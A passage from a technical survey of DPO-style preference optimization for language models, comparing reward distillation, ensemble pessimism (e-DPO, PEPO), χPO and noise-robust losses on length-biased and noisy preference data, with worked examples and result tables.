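At α = 10 the target margin is log 9, or about 2.2, where the policy predicts a 90% chance that people prefer y_w. The formula is the same as DPO's loss on a label that has a 1/α chance of being wrong. Below α = 2 the penalty makes the target margin negative, so the policy would favour the rejected response.

Fisch and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation is simplified, since a real policy can't adjust one response's probability while holding the other's fixed. If the two responses are the only ones possible and start out equally likely, then at β = 1 and α = 10 the margin settles at log 11, or about 2.4. This target is still finite, and the approximation becomes more accurate at smaller β.

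IPO also has a finite target margin, and a suitable α gives p-DPO the same one, but IPO penalizes overshooting much more. At α = 10, a margin 4 units above the target raises p-DPO's loss by 0.3 and IPO's squared loss by 16. IPO therefore holds every pair tightly to the same margin. This is why, in the earlier chain where people prefer y1 to y2 and y2 to y3, adding the implied comparison of y1 over y3 shrank IPO's spread from 2 units to 4/3.

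Fisch and colleagues solved both losses for this chain over a range of settings. The added comparison compressed IPO's probabilities but made no visible difference to p-DPO's. The effect is easy to check at β = 1 and α = 10, with IPO's target also set to log 9 and the three responses equally likely at the start:

| Loss | Comparisons | y1 | y2 | y3 | Log-ratio gap, y1 over y3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
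| IPO | two | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 4.4 |
| IPO | three | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 2.9 |
| p-DPO | two | 0.77 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 3.6 |
| p-DPO | three | 0.76 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 3.1 |

The p-DPO gap shrinks by about 14%, compared with a third for IPO, but the probabilities hardly change. Longer chains make IPO's problem worse. With n responses, adding every implied comparison cuts the distance between the top and bottom responses from n − 1 units to 2(n − 1)/n, which is always less than 2. For ten responses, the distance drops from 9 units to 1.8.

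## Tests of distillation and pessimism on biased preference data

In the main test of reward distillation and pessimism, Fisch and colleagues controlled the length bias in the training data by setting how often the longer of two summaries was preferred.

### Building in a length bias

Fisch and colleagues trained an oracle reward model on the human comparisons in the TL;DR dataset, then used it both to relabel every pair and to score the trained policies' summaries. The oracle preferred the longer summary in 61% of pairs, where "longer" means having at least 10% more tokens. From the relabelled data, they selected seven training sets of 30,000 pairs each. The longer summary won 20% of the pairs in one set, 30% in the next, and so on up to 80%.

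The bias comes only from the choice of which pairs to include. No labels were flipped, so they all still agree with the oracle. In the 20% set, most of the better summaries are short, so a policy can lower its loss by learning to prefer short summaries. The experiment therefore tests how well a method handles a misleading correlation rather than wrong labels.

Fisch and colleagues compared DPO and IPO with d-DPO, p-DPO and two combinations of them. The first combination, dp-DPO, adds p-DPO's penalty to d-DPO. The second, e-DPO, is dp-DPO with five reward models instead of one. All the policies and reward models started from PaLM-2-XS, a small Google language model, and the policies first had supervised fine-tuning on human-written summaries.

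Each policy trained for 10,000 steps on batches of 16 pairs, a little over five passes through the data. The value of β for every DPO variant and the value of IPO's own coefficient were each chosen on a validation set from seven candidates, which for β ranged from 0.01 to 100. DPO's results therefore don't simply reflect a badly chosen β.

For e-DPO, they drew five subsets from each training set, in which the longer summary won 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 80% of the time, and trained one reward model on each. The five models should then differ mainly in how strongly they favor longer summaries. The models were also trained on different amounts of data. In the 20% training set, the longer summary won only 6,000 pairs, so a subset in which it wins 80% of the time can hold at most 7,500 different pairs.

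### What worked at each level of bias

Every method beat the fine-tuned model at every level of bias. Where the longer summary was preferred half the time or less, d-DPO, dp-DPO and e-DPO all beat DPO and IPO (p < 0.01), and e-DPO generally did best. Where it was preferred more than 60% of the time, d-DPO did best, again beating DPO and IPO (p < 0.01). At 60%, which is close to the natural rate, Fisch and colleagues claim no significant advantage for any method.

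The error bars reflect the limited number of test summaries but not the variation between training runs. In pilot studies, the random seed seemed to matter little, but Fisch and colleagues did not check this for every method because of the cost.

The best β was larger for the sets that favoured short summaries. This makes sense because the oracle's rewards don't match the apparent preference for brevity in those sets, and a policy that stays closer to the reference learns less of that preference. A developer who doesn't know how the data are biased therefore can't tell from them which β to use.

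p-DPO gave no benefit over the methods that used distillation. The penalty did have its intended effect on drift. It reduced the growth in KL divergence and the fall in the probabilities of both preferred and rejected summaries. But a policy that drifts less can still drift in the wrong direction, and p-DPO learns from the same misleading labels as DPO.

The penalty was also weak, with a weight γ that rose from 0.0001 to 0.01 during training. At β = 1 and γ = 0.01, the approximate formula for p-DPO's target gives a margin of about 4.6, which means the policy predicts that people prefer the winner 99% of the time. A stronger penalty might have done better, although Fisch and colleagues found that e-DPO performed about as well with a constant γ as with a rising one.

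### Which reward model the policy followed

e-DPO uses whichever of its five reward models fits the policy best. Fisch and colleagues tracked which model that was for each training example. When the training set favoured short summaries, it was usually a model trained on pairs favouring long ones, and vice versa.

A simplified version of the experiment suggests why. Suppose that the winner of every pair is one point better in quality, that one reward model adds a point for being shorter, and that another adds a point for being longer. Their score gaps in favour of the winner are:

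| Pair | Model that likes short summaries | Model that likes long summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter summary won | 2 | 0 |
| Longer summary won | 0 | 2 |

The policy's margins are all zero at the start of training, so a model's distillation loss on a pair is the square of its gap. If the shorter summary wins 80% of the pairs, the average loss is 3.2 for the model that favors short summaries and 0.8 for the model that favors long ones. The minimum therefore selects the model that favors long summaries, and training then moves the policy closer to it. If the longer summary wins 80% of the pairs, the two losses swap.

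Fisch and colleagues attribute e-DPO's success to the policy learning from reward models that don't share the bias of its training set. They add that e-DPO helps most when the data favour short summaries because the oracle doesn't share that bias either. The same reasoning may explain why e-DPO lost its lead when the data favoured long summaries, since the policy then learned from reward models that favour short ones, which the oracle doesn't.

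e-DPO's advantage therefore depends partly on the oracle. It learned from the original human comparisons and inherited their taste for length, so an ensemble that pulls against short-summary data pulls toward the oracle. With an oracle that preferred short summaries, e-DPO might have done best on the opposite half of the training sets. The experiment can't show whether e-DPO finds the better reward model or only the one that disagrees with the data.

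### An ensemble designed around a known bias

Fisch and colleagues knew that length was the problem because they had biased the data themselves, and they built their ensemble to vary in that respect. They also tried an ensemble of checkpoints from a single reward model's training run, which doesn't require knowing the bias in advance, but it gave no gain.

Other ensembles that don't target a known bias may disagree too little to be useful. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) trained five small GPT-2 reward models, each on a different random 90% sample of Anthropic's helpfulness-harmlessness data. On test pairs, the models' predicted preference probabilities had an average standard deviation of only 0.04, even though the ensemble was only 66% accurate.

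More data of the same kind wouldn't help either. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) explains that DPO relies on irrelevant features even with unlimited comparisons, because these features either predict the winner directly or correlate with something that does. Every reward model trained on a random sample of such data can learn to rely on the same features. One remedy is to add pairs of responses that are equally good but differ in the irrelevant feature, and to pick the winner at random. This too requires a developer to know which feature is irrelevant.

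In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) add a bias parameter to the margin for each annotator, which applies when only one of the two responses has a declared attribute, such as being long. They prove that if all annotators favour the attribute equally, no set of judgments can distinguish a shared bias from a real difference in quality, so someone has to decide which it is. In their tests on data with planted biases, BA-DPO removed 81% to 95% of the shift that DPO caused. On data from real annotators, it removed about half of the increase in response length that DPO caused.

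Those planted biases concerned the gender and race suggested by a signature at the end of each response. When Ferrara and colleagues declared only one of the two attributes, the method removed only part of that bias and the other stayed in the policy. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues more generally that correcting a single bias redirects optimization toward others. An ensemble whose members differ only in how they reward length may have the same weakness, and an experiment with one planted bias can't reveal it.

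### The test without a planted bias

Fisch and colleagues' comparison of d-DPO with DPO on Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, which had no added bias, also covered e-DPO:

| Comparison | Wins (%) | Ties (%) | Losses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO against the fine-tuned model | 64.2 | 1.0 | 34.8 |
| d-DPO against the fine-tuned model | 65.6 | 1.0 | 33.3 |
| e-DPO against the fine-tuned model | 65.8 | 1.3 | 32.9 |
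| d-DPO against DPO | 48.2 | 3.6 | 48.2 |
| e-DPO against DPO | 49.7 | 3.4 | 46.9 |

The paper describes the gains as modest, which may overstate them. A 2.8-point lead in direct comparison would need roughly 4,700 test prompts to be significant at the usual 5% level, and the paper gives no significance test for these results. The safest conclusion is that distillation does no harm on ordinary data.

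### Independent tests of single-model distillation

Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, compared d-DPO with their own method, DP3O. DP3O trains the policy on preference probabilities predicted by an explicit reward model, optionally mixed with the original labels. This makes it closer to the KL version of distillation that Sun and colleagues studied than to d-DPO's squared loss.

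They used a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model to relabel Anthropic dialogues, drawing each label at random with the Bradley-Terry probability, and then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on 4,700 prompts. In two further versions they flipped 30% or 45% of the preferences. The table shows each policy's average win rate against the fine-tuned model and against the preferred answers in the data, with the gold model as judge:

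| Method | No added noise (%) | 30% flipped (%) | 45% flipped (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| d-DPO | 64.6 | 55.3 | 37.8 |
| DP3O | 68.0 | 59.6 | 39.9 |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 72.7 | 54.4 | 11.3 |

Without added noise, d-DPO leads DPO by 1.3 points, which is within the range of chance for 2,500 test prompts. At 30% noise it leads by 6 points, which is outside that range. At 45% noise the labels contain almost no information, so a reward model can learn little from them.

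The last row shows that relying more heavily on a bad reward model can do harm. With 45% noise, iterative DPO, which uses a learned reward model to choose new training answers, made the policy much worse than the fine-tuned model it started from. d-DPO used the same kind of reward model only on the original pairs and did no worse than DPO.

Another experiment in the paper suggests why distillation helps with noisy labels. Zhang and colleagues chose the winner of every training pair at random and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model for three epochs, either with DPO or as an explicit reward model. DPO memorized the random labels, and its training loss fell almost to zero, while the reward model's loss stayed at the level of guessing. The architectures differed only at the output, where the reward model gives each answer a single score and DPO can adjust the probability of every token.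 Because the reward model did not memorize the random labels, it could not pass them on to a policy.

The benefits were less clear with larger models and ordinary data. Zhang and colleagues trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on UltraFeedback, without added noise. In the last row of the table, the score is the average accuracy on six tests of knowledge and reasoning:

| Benchmark | Mistral-7B, DPO | Mistral-7B, d-DPO | Llama-3-8B, DPO | Llama-3-8B, d-DPO |
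|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval2, length-controlled (%) | 15.1 | 16.6 | 18.2 | 17.3 |
| MT-Bench (score) | 5.9 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| Six knowledge and reasoning tests (%) | 59.2 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 64.2 |

d-DPO was ahead in only two of the six comparisons. The comparison is also loose, because Zhang and colleagues took baseline results from the paper that introduced SimPO, so the DPO and d-DPO models may have come from different training set-ups. Still, the pattern agrees with the results of Sun and colleagues, whose squared distillation also trailed DPO when the labels were correct.

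*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) also provides some independent evidence about length, using a reward model already trained to counteract length bias. REBEL, which matches score differences as d-DPO does, produced policies with no visible trend between length and quality, while DPO and SimPO, which used only the same model's rankings, produced policies with a clear trend. SimPO's answers were shorter than DPO's but just as biased. Training on scores can therefore transmit a correction that rankings lose, provided that the reward model has already been corrected.

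### An independent test of the ensemble

Nath and colleagues included e-DPO when they tested DRDO on news articles with Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model. Human-written summaries beat e-DPO's 54.4% of the time and DPO's 58.5% of the time. With about 1,000 articles, this 4-point gap is of borderline statistical significance.

The comparisons with DRDO show no such advantage. Nath and colleagues also trained on two subsets of about 10,000 pairs to see how the methods handle unclear preferences. One contained very different summaries that annotators had judged confidently, and the other contained similar summaries that they had been unsure about.

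| Training data | DRDO's win rate against DPO (%) | DRDO's win rate against e-DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 80.8 | 78.3 |
| Clear preferences | 79.1 | 80.9 |
| Unclear preferences | 79.8 | 79.0 |

e-DPO should help most on the unclear pairs, where the right reward is most uncertain, but there it did less than one point better than DPO. In a further test on general instructions, DRDO beat the two methods equally often, about 62% of the time. These are indirect comparisons by researchers with a competing method, but they give no sign that e-DPO's advantage on length-biased data carries over to data without a planted bias. Nath and colleagues add that the need to construct the set of reward models carefully limits e-DPO's practical use.

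## Pessimism from an ensemble of policies, without a reward model

e-DPO gets its pessimism from several explicit reward models, which a developer has to choose carefully and train first. But every DPO-trained policy already encodes an implicit reward, so several such policies amount to several reward estimates. Barla and colleagues built their method, PEPO (pessimistic ensemble-based preference optimization), on this idea.

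### Training and combining the members

PEPO has three steps:

1. Split the preference data into L parts that don't overlap.
2. Train one policy on each part with a slightly shifted DPO loss, −log σ(m + λ).
3. Give each response the lowest normalized probability that any of these policies assigns it, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.

The policies share one frozen language model. Each policy trains only an adapter, a set of extra weights about 1% the size of the model, so a larger ensemble needs little extra memory.

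The shift λ lowers the margin that a member fits to the same data. In the theory, λ depends on how often a pair appears. If A beat B in 7 of 10 comparisons, plain DPO fits a margin of log(7/3), or 0.85. With the shift, the member fits the margin for 7 wins out of 12, which is log(7/5), or 0.34. In the experiments, λ was 0.1 for every pair, and other values made little difference. Barla and colleagues regard the third step as the main source of pessimism.

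To illustrate the third step, suppose PEPO has two members and β is 0.5. Each member has learned from its half of the data that A is one point better than B. No comparison includes C, and the members generalize to it differently. The first correctly gives C the same implicit reward as B, while the second gives it two points more.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
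| First member | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Second member | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.83 |
| Lowest probabilities, rescaled | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.34 |
| Lowest normalized probabilities, rescaled | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Taking the lowest raw probabilities penalizes A unfairly. The second member gives A only 0.15 because it has moved so much probability to C, but the ratio of A's probability to B's is the same in both members. PEPO therefore normalizes each member first. It averages the member's log-ratios to the reference over the responses to the same prompt in the other members' data, and subtracts that average from all the member's log-ratios. After this correction, the two members have the same values for A and B and differ only on C, where PEPO uses the lower value.

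The example works because one member is right about C. If both overrated it, the combination would too. This could easily happen, since the members start from the same model and learn from random parts of the same data. Pessimism also offers no safe choice when no response is good under all the plausible rewards, as an example in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) illustrates.

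### Sampling from the combination

Nobody can rescale the lowest probabilities over all possible responses, but rejection sampling makes that unnecessary. The developer draws a response from one member and keeps it with a probability equal to the lowest normalized value divided by that member's own. In the example, draws of A or B from the second member always survive, and draws of C survive 2% of the time, so about 18% of draws succeed. (The paper's formula leaves the normalization out of the denominator, which can push the ratio above 1.)

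An alternative that takes less computation applies the rule token by token. For each possible next token, it takes the lowest probability that any member gives, then rescales over the vocabulary. This version leaves out the normalization, so for one-token answers it would give the fourth row of the table instead of the fifth. It also doesn't account for later tokens, so if the members agree on how an answer should begin but disagree about every way of continuing it, the rule would still choose that beginning.

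### Two kinds of coverage

Barla and colleagues' claim that PEPO provably avoids overoptimization rests on a quantity called concentrability, which measures how well the data cover a policy. It is the average, over the policy's own responses, of

π(y)/π_data(y)

where π_data is the distribution that produced the responses in the data. Suppose that this distribution yields A half the time, B 49.9% of the time and C 0.1% of the time. A policy that always answers A has a concentrability of 2, and one that always answers C has 1,000.

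Single-policy concentrability is the value for the policy the learner is meant to match. All-policy concentrability is the largest value for any policy it could learn. The number of comparisons a guarantee requires grows in proportion to one or the other. To do nearly as well as always answering A, a method with a single-policy guarantee needs enough data about A. A method with only an all-policy guarantee may need 500 times as much, because a few unlucky comparisons could make C look best and cause the method to switch to it.

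Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, treat a single-policy guarantee as a certificate of robustness to overoptimization. If the reference policy produced the data, its own concentrability is 1, so the guarantee also implies that training can't make the policy much worse than it started. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), a theory overview, pessimism is what allows the weaker coverage requirement. However, the guarantee applies to the exact optimum of a loss, while overoptimization in experiments is usually a decline partway through training.

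### PEPO's guarantee and the choice of L

PEPO's main theorem bounds its shortfall against any competing policy, measured in true reward minus the KL penalty. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the shortfall is at most proportional to

√(C · e^R · P · K² / N)

Here C is the competing policy's concentrability, R the largest possible reward, P the number of prompts, K the number of possible responses to each prompt and N the number of comparisons. A second bound shrinks faster, as 1/N, and is tighter when β is large.

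The theorem covers only the tabular case, in which every response to every prompt has its own separate probability. There are 10^94 possible responses of 20 tokens, so K² makes the bound meaningless for a language model. The required number of ensemble members also grows with K, as 3.5 · log(P · K²/δ), where δ is the accepted chance of failure. For a single prompt with 20-token responses and δ = 0.05, that is about 1,500 members, while the language-model experiments used two to four.

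One step of the proof also looks faulty. It requires each policy in the ensemble to understate both A's lead over B and B's lead over A, which is impossible because one lead is the negative of the other. The idea may well hold in a repaired form, since several independent estimates rarely all err in the same direction.

The theory is more useful as a guide to choosing the ensemble size L. A larger ensemble is more likely to include a member that is pessimistic enough about any given response, but each member learns from less data and so makes larger errors. The best L is therefore the smallest one that ensures pessimism. In a toy test with 20 possible responses, the theorem would require 32 members at δ = 0.05. Barla and colleagues found the best response with every ensemble size they tried, and L = 3 performed best.

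### A stricter penalty on drift

Chi-squared preference optimization (χPO), by Huang and colleagues, gets a single-policy guarantee by changing one line of DPO. Wherever DPO uses log(π/π_ref), χPO uses

π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref)

The extra term comes from adding a χ² penalty to the KL penalty. The χ² penalty grows with the average of π/π_ref over the policy's own responses. Under the KL penalty alone, the best policy can make a response up to about e^(R/β) times as likely as the reference does. With both penalties, the limit is 1 + R/β, up to a constant factor. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are roughly 22,000 and 11.

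Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four responses. Under the reference policy, a safe response worth 0.5 has a probability of one half. Two rare responses, one worth 1 and the other 0, have a probability of 1/(2n) each, where n is the number of comparisons, and a worthless fourth response has the rest. The data have about a 14% chance of containing neither rare response, in which case the learner may confuse the two. With n = 1,000 and β = 0.05, a DPO policy that confuses them gives the worthless rare response a probability of 0.96. A χPO policy with the same wrong rewards gives it 0.005 and the safe response 0.99. Raising β to 0.15 increases DPO's expected reward to 0.47 in this case, but as n grows, DPO's expected reward approaches 0.5 far more slowly than χPO's, even with the best β.

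Their experiment used a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on the TL;DR summaries, with GPT-4o as judge and three random seeds:

| β | Epochs | χPO win rate (%) | DPO win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

χPO is much less sensitive to a badly chosen β or an overlong run, but it isn't immune, since it also lost 8 points between the second and fourth epochs at β = 0.05. It drifted less than DPO at the same β, and a larger β might have given DPO some of the same protection. At the standard setting of one epoch and β = 0.05, the two methods were level.

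The guarantee assumes that the model can express the optimal policy, and Gopalan and colleagues doubt that real networks can. It also assumes that the responses in the data came from the reference policy, because χPO uses a response's probability under that policy to measure how well the data cover it.

Barla and colleagues built a case with three responses where this goes wrong. The best response makes up 93% of the data, but the reference policy almost always gives a poor one. χPO treats the best response as unreliable because it is rare under the reference, so it stays with the poor one. PEPO finds the best response because its ensemble members were trained on many examples of it and agree about it.

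### DPO with a supervised loss

The guarantee that Liu and colleagues proved for DPO plus a supervised loss is also single-policy. It requires the data to cover the baseline policy that the supervised loss imitates, and the preferred responses meet this requirement. Liu and colleagues argue that β changes only the size of DPO's gradient on a pair, while the supervised loss also changes its direction.

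Huang and colleagues prove that when the convexity condition behind that guarantee doesn't hold, the combined loss can fail much as DPO does, with no setting that avoids both overoptimization and excessive caution.

In Liu and colleagues' own tests on 7-billion-parameter models, adding the supervised term raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval2 win rate from 21.2% to 23.3% on a Mistral-based model and from 15.4% to 15.5% on a Gemma-based one. GPT-4 preferred the answers of models trained with the term to those of DPO models in 56% and 54% of direct comparisons, but with only 150 prompts each, both results could be due to chance. Im and colleagues reported a much worse score for a supervised variant, probably because it was poorly tuned.

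Barla and colleagues object that χPO and the supervised loss both require knowing the distribution that produced the data, which developers often don't know. UltraFeedback, for example, contains answers from many models, including GPT-4, whose probabilities are not public. The objection is strong against χPO but weaker against the supervised loss, which needs samples from a baseline policy but not their probabilities, and the dataset supplies samples.

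### PEPO on UltraFeedback

Barla and colleagues trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and the 34-billion-parameter Yi model on UltraFeedback, with β = 0.1. After each epoch, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model compared each model's answers to the 805 AlpacaEval2 prompts with those of its starting model.

DPO's win rate rose for the first few epochs and then fell sharply on every model. PEPO's rose and levelled off when the ensemble size L was large enough, which meant three members for Llama and two for the 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and Zephyr. Adding more members lowered the win rate on Mistral and Zephyr, as the theory predicts when each member has too little data.

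The comparison with the rivals uses each method's best epoch:

| Model | PEPO, token by token (%) | χPO (%) | DPO plus supervised loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.1 | 70.7 | 69.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 87.2 | 82.8 | 72.4 |

The standard errors are 1.2 to 1.6 points, so PEPO's lead of four to five points over χPO is probably not just noise from the choice of prompts. But every run used the same random seed, and χPO ran with the settings from its original publication, which were not tuned for these models. Barla and colleagues describe the results on Yi as convincing too, but they give no win rate in the text.

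Part of the plateau may come from slower training. Each member is trained on only 1/L of the data, so with three members, each takes a third as many gradient steps per epoch as DPO, and six epochs give it as many steps as DPO takes in two. Plotting win rate against KL divergence, or against steps per member, would help separate this effect from pessimism.

In these runs, a higher validation loss was associated with a better win rate, so stopping DPO at the lowest validation loss cannot replace the ensemble.

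### What the ensemble costs

Training an ensemble takes no more compute in total. With four members on four GPUs, an epoch on the Llama model took 0.9 hours, compared with 3.6 hours on one GPU. Generation takes more compute because every member has to process every token.

On one A100 GPU, generating and judging the AlpacaEval2 answers took about 80 hours with exact rejection sampling and about 1.25 hours with the token-level rule. As training went on, the members agreed on fewer whole answers, so the sampler rejected almost everything and reached its limit of about 16 attempts per answer. A milder rule, which replaces the members' lowest probability with their mean minus a tenth of their standard deviation, accepted about 80% of draws and cut the time to about 4 hours. Rejection sampling gave the best win rates on Llama, but the token-level rule came close, and Barla and colleagues used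 that rule for their main results.

PEPO also doesn't produce a single trained model. Its final policy is a rule for combining the ensemble members, so a developer can't use it as the starting checkpoint for further training. Barla and colleagues recommend using it for the last step of a training pipeline and leave a single-model version to future work.

### Penalizing uncertain rewards inside the DPO loss

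Other methods penalize disagreement within the ensemble instead of taking its lowest value. The evidence for this penalty is better in RLHF than in DPO. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024), a policy trained on the average score of several reward models still overoptimized on summarization. Subtracting a penalty for the models' disagreement stopped the decline across four seeds, which suggests that averaging alone is not enough.

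*Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* brings the idea to DPO. With u(y) for the standard deviation of an ensemble's scores for a response, its simpler version has the loss

−log σ(m + u(y_w) − u(y_l))

An uncertain winner thus gets a smaller update. But if both responses are equally uncertain, the two terms cancel and the pair trains as usual. The main version avoids this by multiplying each response's reward by e^(−u/τ), where τ is a constant. However, the result then depends on where zero lies on the reward scale, which comparisons can't determine. Uncertainty lowers a positive reward, as intended, but raises a negative one, for example from −2 to −1.

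The only test used GPT-2 Medium, a 355-million-parameter model, on Anthropic's dialogues. On 500 prompts, the multiplied version had an average reward of 0.10, compared with 0.00 for DPO and 0.31 for the preferred answers in the data. The simpler version did about as well as DPO. The scores came from the same kind of small reward models that supplied the uncertainty estimates. A policy could therefore have scored well by learning to produce answers that such models score highly, so the gain is weak evidence that the answers improved.

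## Losses that allow for wrong or uncertain labels

Several groups have changed DPO's loss itself, rather than adding ensembles or reward models, so that it no longer treats a single label as certain.

When each pair has only one label, DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin in favor of the response labeled as preferred grows, however large it gets. If 80% of people would prefer A to B, a single comparison will favor B 20% of the time, and DPO will then keep increasing the margin for the response that most people like less.

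In *ROPO* (2024), Liang, Chen and colleagues cite studies that put the share of wrong or ambiguous preference labels at 20% to 40%. DPO handles such labels badly because it weights each pair's gradient by σ(−m), which is largest when the policy has already learned the opposite ranking. A label that contradicts the rest of the data therefore gets the largest update.

### IPO's fixed target

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace the infinite margins to the quantity that DPO and RLHF maximize. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that quantity is the log-odds that a response wins, which are infinite when a response always wins. IPO instead maximizes the probability of winning, minus the KL penalty. That probability can't exceed 1, so the penalty always has some effect.

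They tested this only on toy problems and trained no language models. One of the problems was the three-response case that Tang and colleagues also used, where β sets a limit for IPO but not for DPO.

A fixed target still doesn't constrain responses that are missing from the data, as *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves for IPO. The target is also relative to the reference policy, so a policy that fits it perfectly can still give the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one, as *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out. If the reference makes the rejected response 20 times as likely as the preferred one, a policy that meets a target log-ratio gap of 2 still makes it 2.7 times as likely. Any method that limits drift from the reference has this effect, and so does the KL-penalized optimum.

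### Smoothing the label

Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, assumes that each label has a chance ε of being wrong. Its loss is a weighted average of DPO's loss on the label and DPO's loss on the reversed label:

(1 − ε) · [−log σ(m)] + ε · [−log σ(−m)]

If a fraction ε of the labels is assumed to be wrong, the expected loss simplifies to DPO's loss plus εm, where m is the margin. The added term grows with the margin, and the total is lowest at m = log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 2.2 at an error rate of 10% and 0.4 at 40%. The approximate form of p-DPO's penalty gives the same loss, with 1/α in place of ε.

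The table compares the losses at four margins, with IPO's target at 1 and ε at 0.1. The push is how much the loss falls per unit of extra margin, so a negative push narrows the margin.

| Margin | DPO loss | DPO push | IPO loss | IPO push | Conservative DPO loss | Conservative DPO push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 5.01 | 0.99 | 36 | 12 | 4.51 | 0.89 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 1 | 2 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
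| 2 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 1 | −2 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 81 | −18 | 1.00 | −0.10 |

At a margin of 10, DPO has almost stopped increasing the margin, while IPO reduces it strongly and conservative DPO reduces it slightly. The first row shows what happens when the policy strongly prefers the response labeled as worse, which is where labeling mistakes are likely. There, conservative DPO's gradient is almost as large as DPO's, and IPO's is six times its size at a margin of zero. IPO and conservative DPO both limit how far the policy fits a wrong label, but neither does much to weaken that label's influence on training.

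### Correcting the loss for flips

In *Provably Robust DPO* (2024), Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan object that conservative DPO is biased. If annotators flip a share ε of the labels at random, its average over the flips is not the DPO loss on clean labels. Their alternative, robust DPO, subtracts the loss on the reversed label instead of adding it:

[(1 − ε) · (−log σ(m)) − ε · (−log σ(−m))] / (1 − 2ε)

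Averaged over random label flips, this loss equals the DPO loss on clean labels. On any single pair, however, it simplifies to the DPO loss minus εm/(1 − 2ε), where ε is the flip rate and m is the margin, so it has no lower bound. At ε = 0.1 and a margin of 10, the loss is −1.25, and it falls by another 0.125 for each further unit of margin. A policy that memorizes its pairs can therefore keep lowering the loss by increasing the margins, and this loss pushes it to do so harder than DPO does, whether the labels are right or wrong.

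Unbiasedness and bounded margins are therefore different goals. The next table shows the margin at which each loss is lowest when the true margin is 1, first with one label on the pair and then with many labels, of which annotators flipped 10%:

| Loss | Margin with one label | Margin with many labels |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | infinite | 0.78 |
| IPO | 1 | 0.37 |
| Conservative DPO, ε = 0.1 | 2.2 | 0.61 |
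| Robust DPO, ε = 0.1 | infinite | 1 |

Only robust DPO recovers the true margin when each pair has many labels, and only conservative DPO and IPO keep the margin finite when each pair has one. A language model falls somewhere between these cases, because it has one label per pair but shares parameters across similar pairs.

Robust DPO also needs the right error rate. Setting ε to 0.2 in the last row raises the margin with many labels to 1.4, and setting it to 0.4 makes the margin infinite. Conservative DPO is less sensitive to ε, because a wrong value shifts its target but the target stays finite. Even with the right rate, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' theory implies that robust DPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data as DPO with clean labels, which is 1.6 times as much at a 10% error rate and 25 times at 40%.

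### Weakening the pull of suspect pairs

Liang and colleagues' method, ROPO, adds a second term to DPO's loss:

[4α/(1 + α)²] · [−log σ(m) + α · σ(−m)]

At the paper's setting of α = 14, the push is 1.0 at a margin of zero and 0.27 at a margin of −5. A label that strongly conflicts with the policy's current ranking therefore has about a quarter of the push of one for which the policy ranks neither response higher. Under DPO, the conflicting label has twice the push.

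Between training rounds, ROPO also filters out the 20% of pairs with the highest loss. For each dropped pair, the policy writes new responses to the prompt, and ROPO adds a pair that labels one of the original responses as better than a new one. The filter depends on the loss being higher for wrong labels. In a test with Llama-2-7B, when pairs were ranked by ROPO's loss, 60% of the top fifth had wrong labels, compared with 34% when they were ranked by DPO's loss.

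Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, go further. They look for a loss whose pull from a wrong label vanishes as the policy becomes certain that it is wrong, a property called redescending, and prove that DPO, IPO, conservative DPO and robust DPO all lack it. Their own loss, Hölder-DPO, is

−(1 + γ) · σ(m)^γ + γ · σ(m)^(1+γ)

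At their default of γ = 2, the push is 0.375 at a margin of zero and 0.0003 at −5.

For both the σ(−m) term in ROPO and the whole Hölder-DPO loss at γ = 2, the loss on a label plus the loss on the reversed label is the same at every margin. Random flips therefore shrink the differences in average loss between policies but don't change which policy is best, provided that annotators flip fewer than half the labels. So the developer doesn't need to know the error rate. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) shows that this tolerance extends to flips that are more common in one direction, since the order of responses in a pair is arbitrary.

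The drawback is that such a loss does not reflect how strong a preference is. If there are many labels and 68% of them favour A, the Hölder-DPO loss at γ = 2 is lowest at an infinite margin, as it would be if all of them did. ROPO keeps some of DPO's loss partly for this reason, but in the many-label case above its margin is still about 2.9 when the true margin is 1. Both losses protect against wrong labels, but neither limits the margins of labels the policy agrees with.

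### Planning for the worst label distribution

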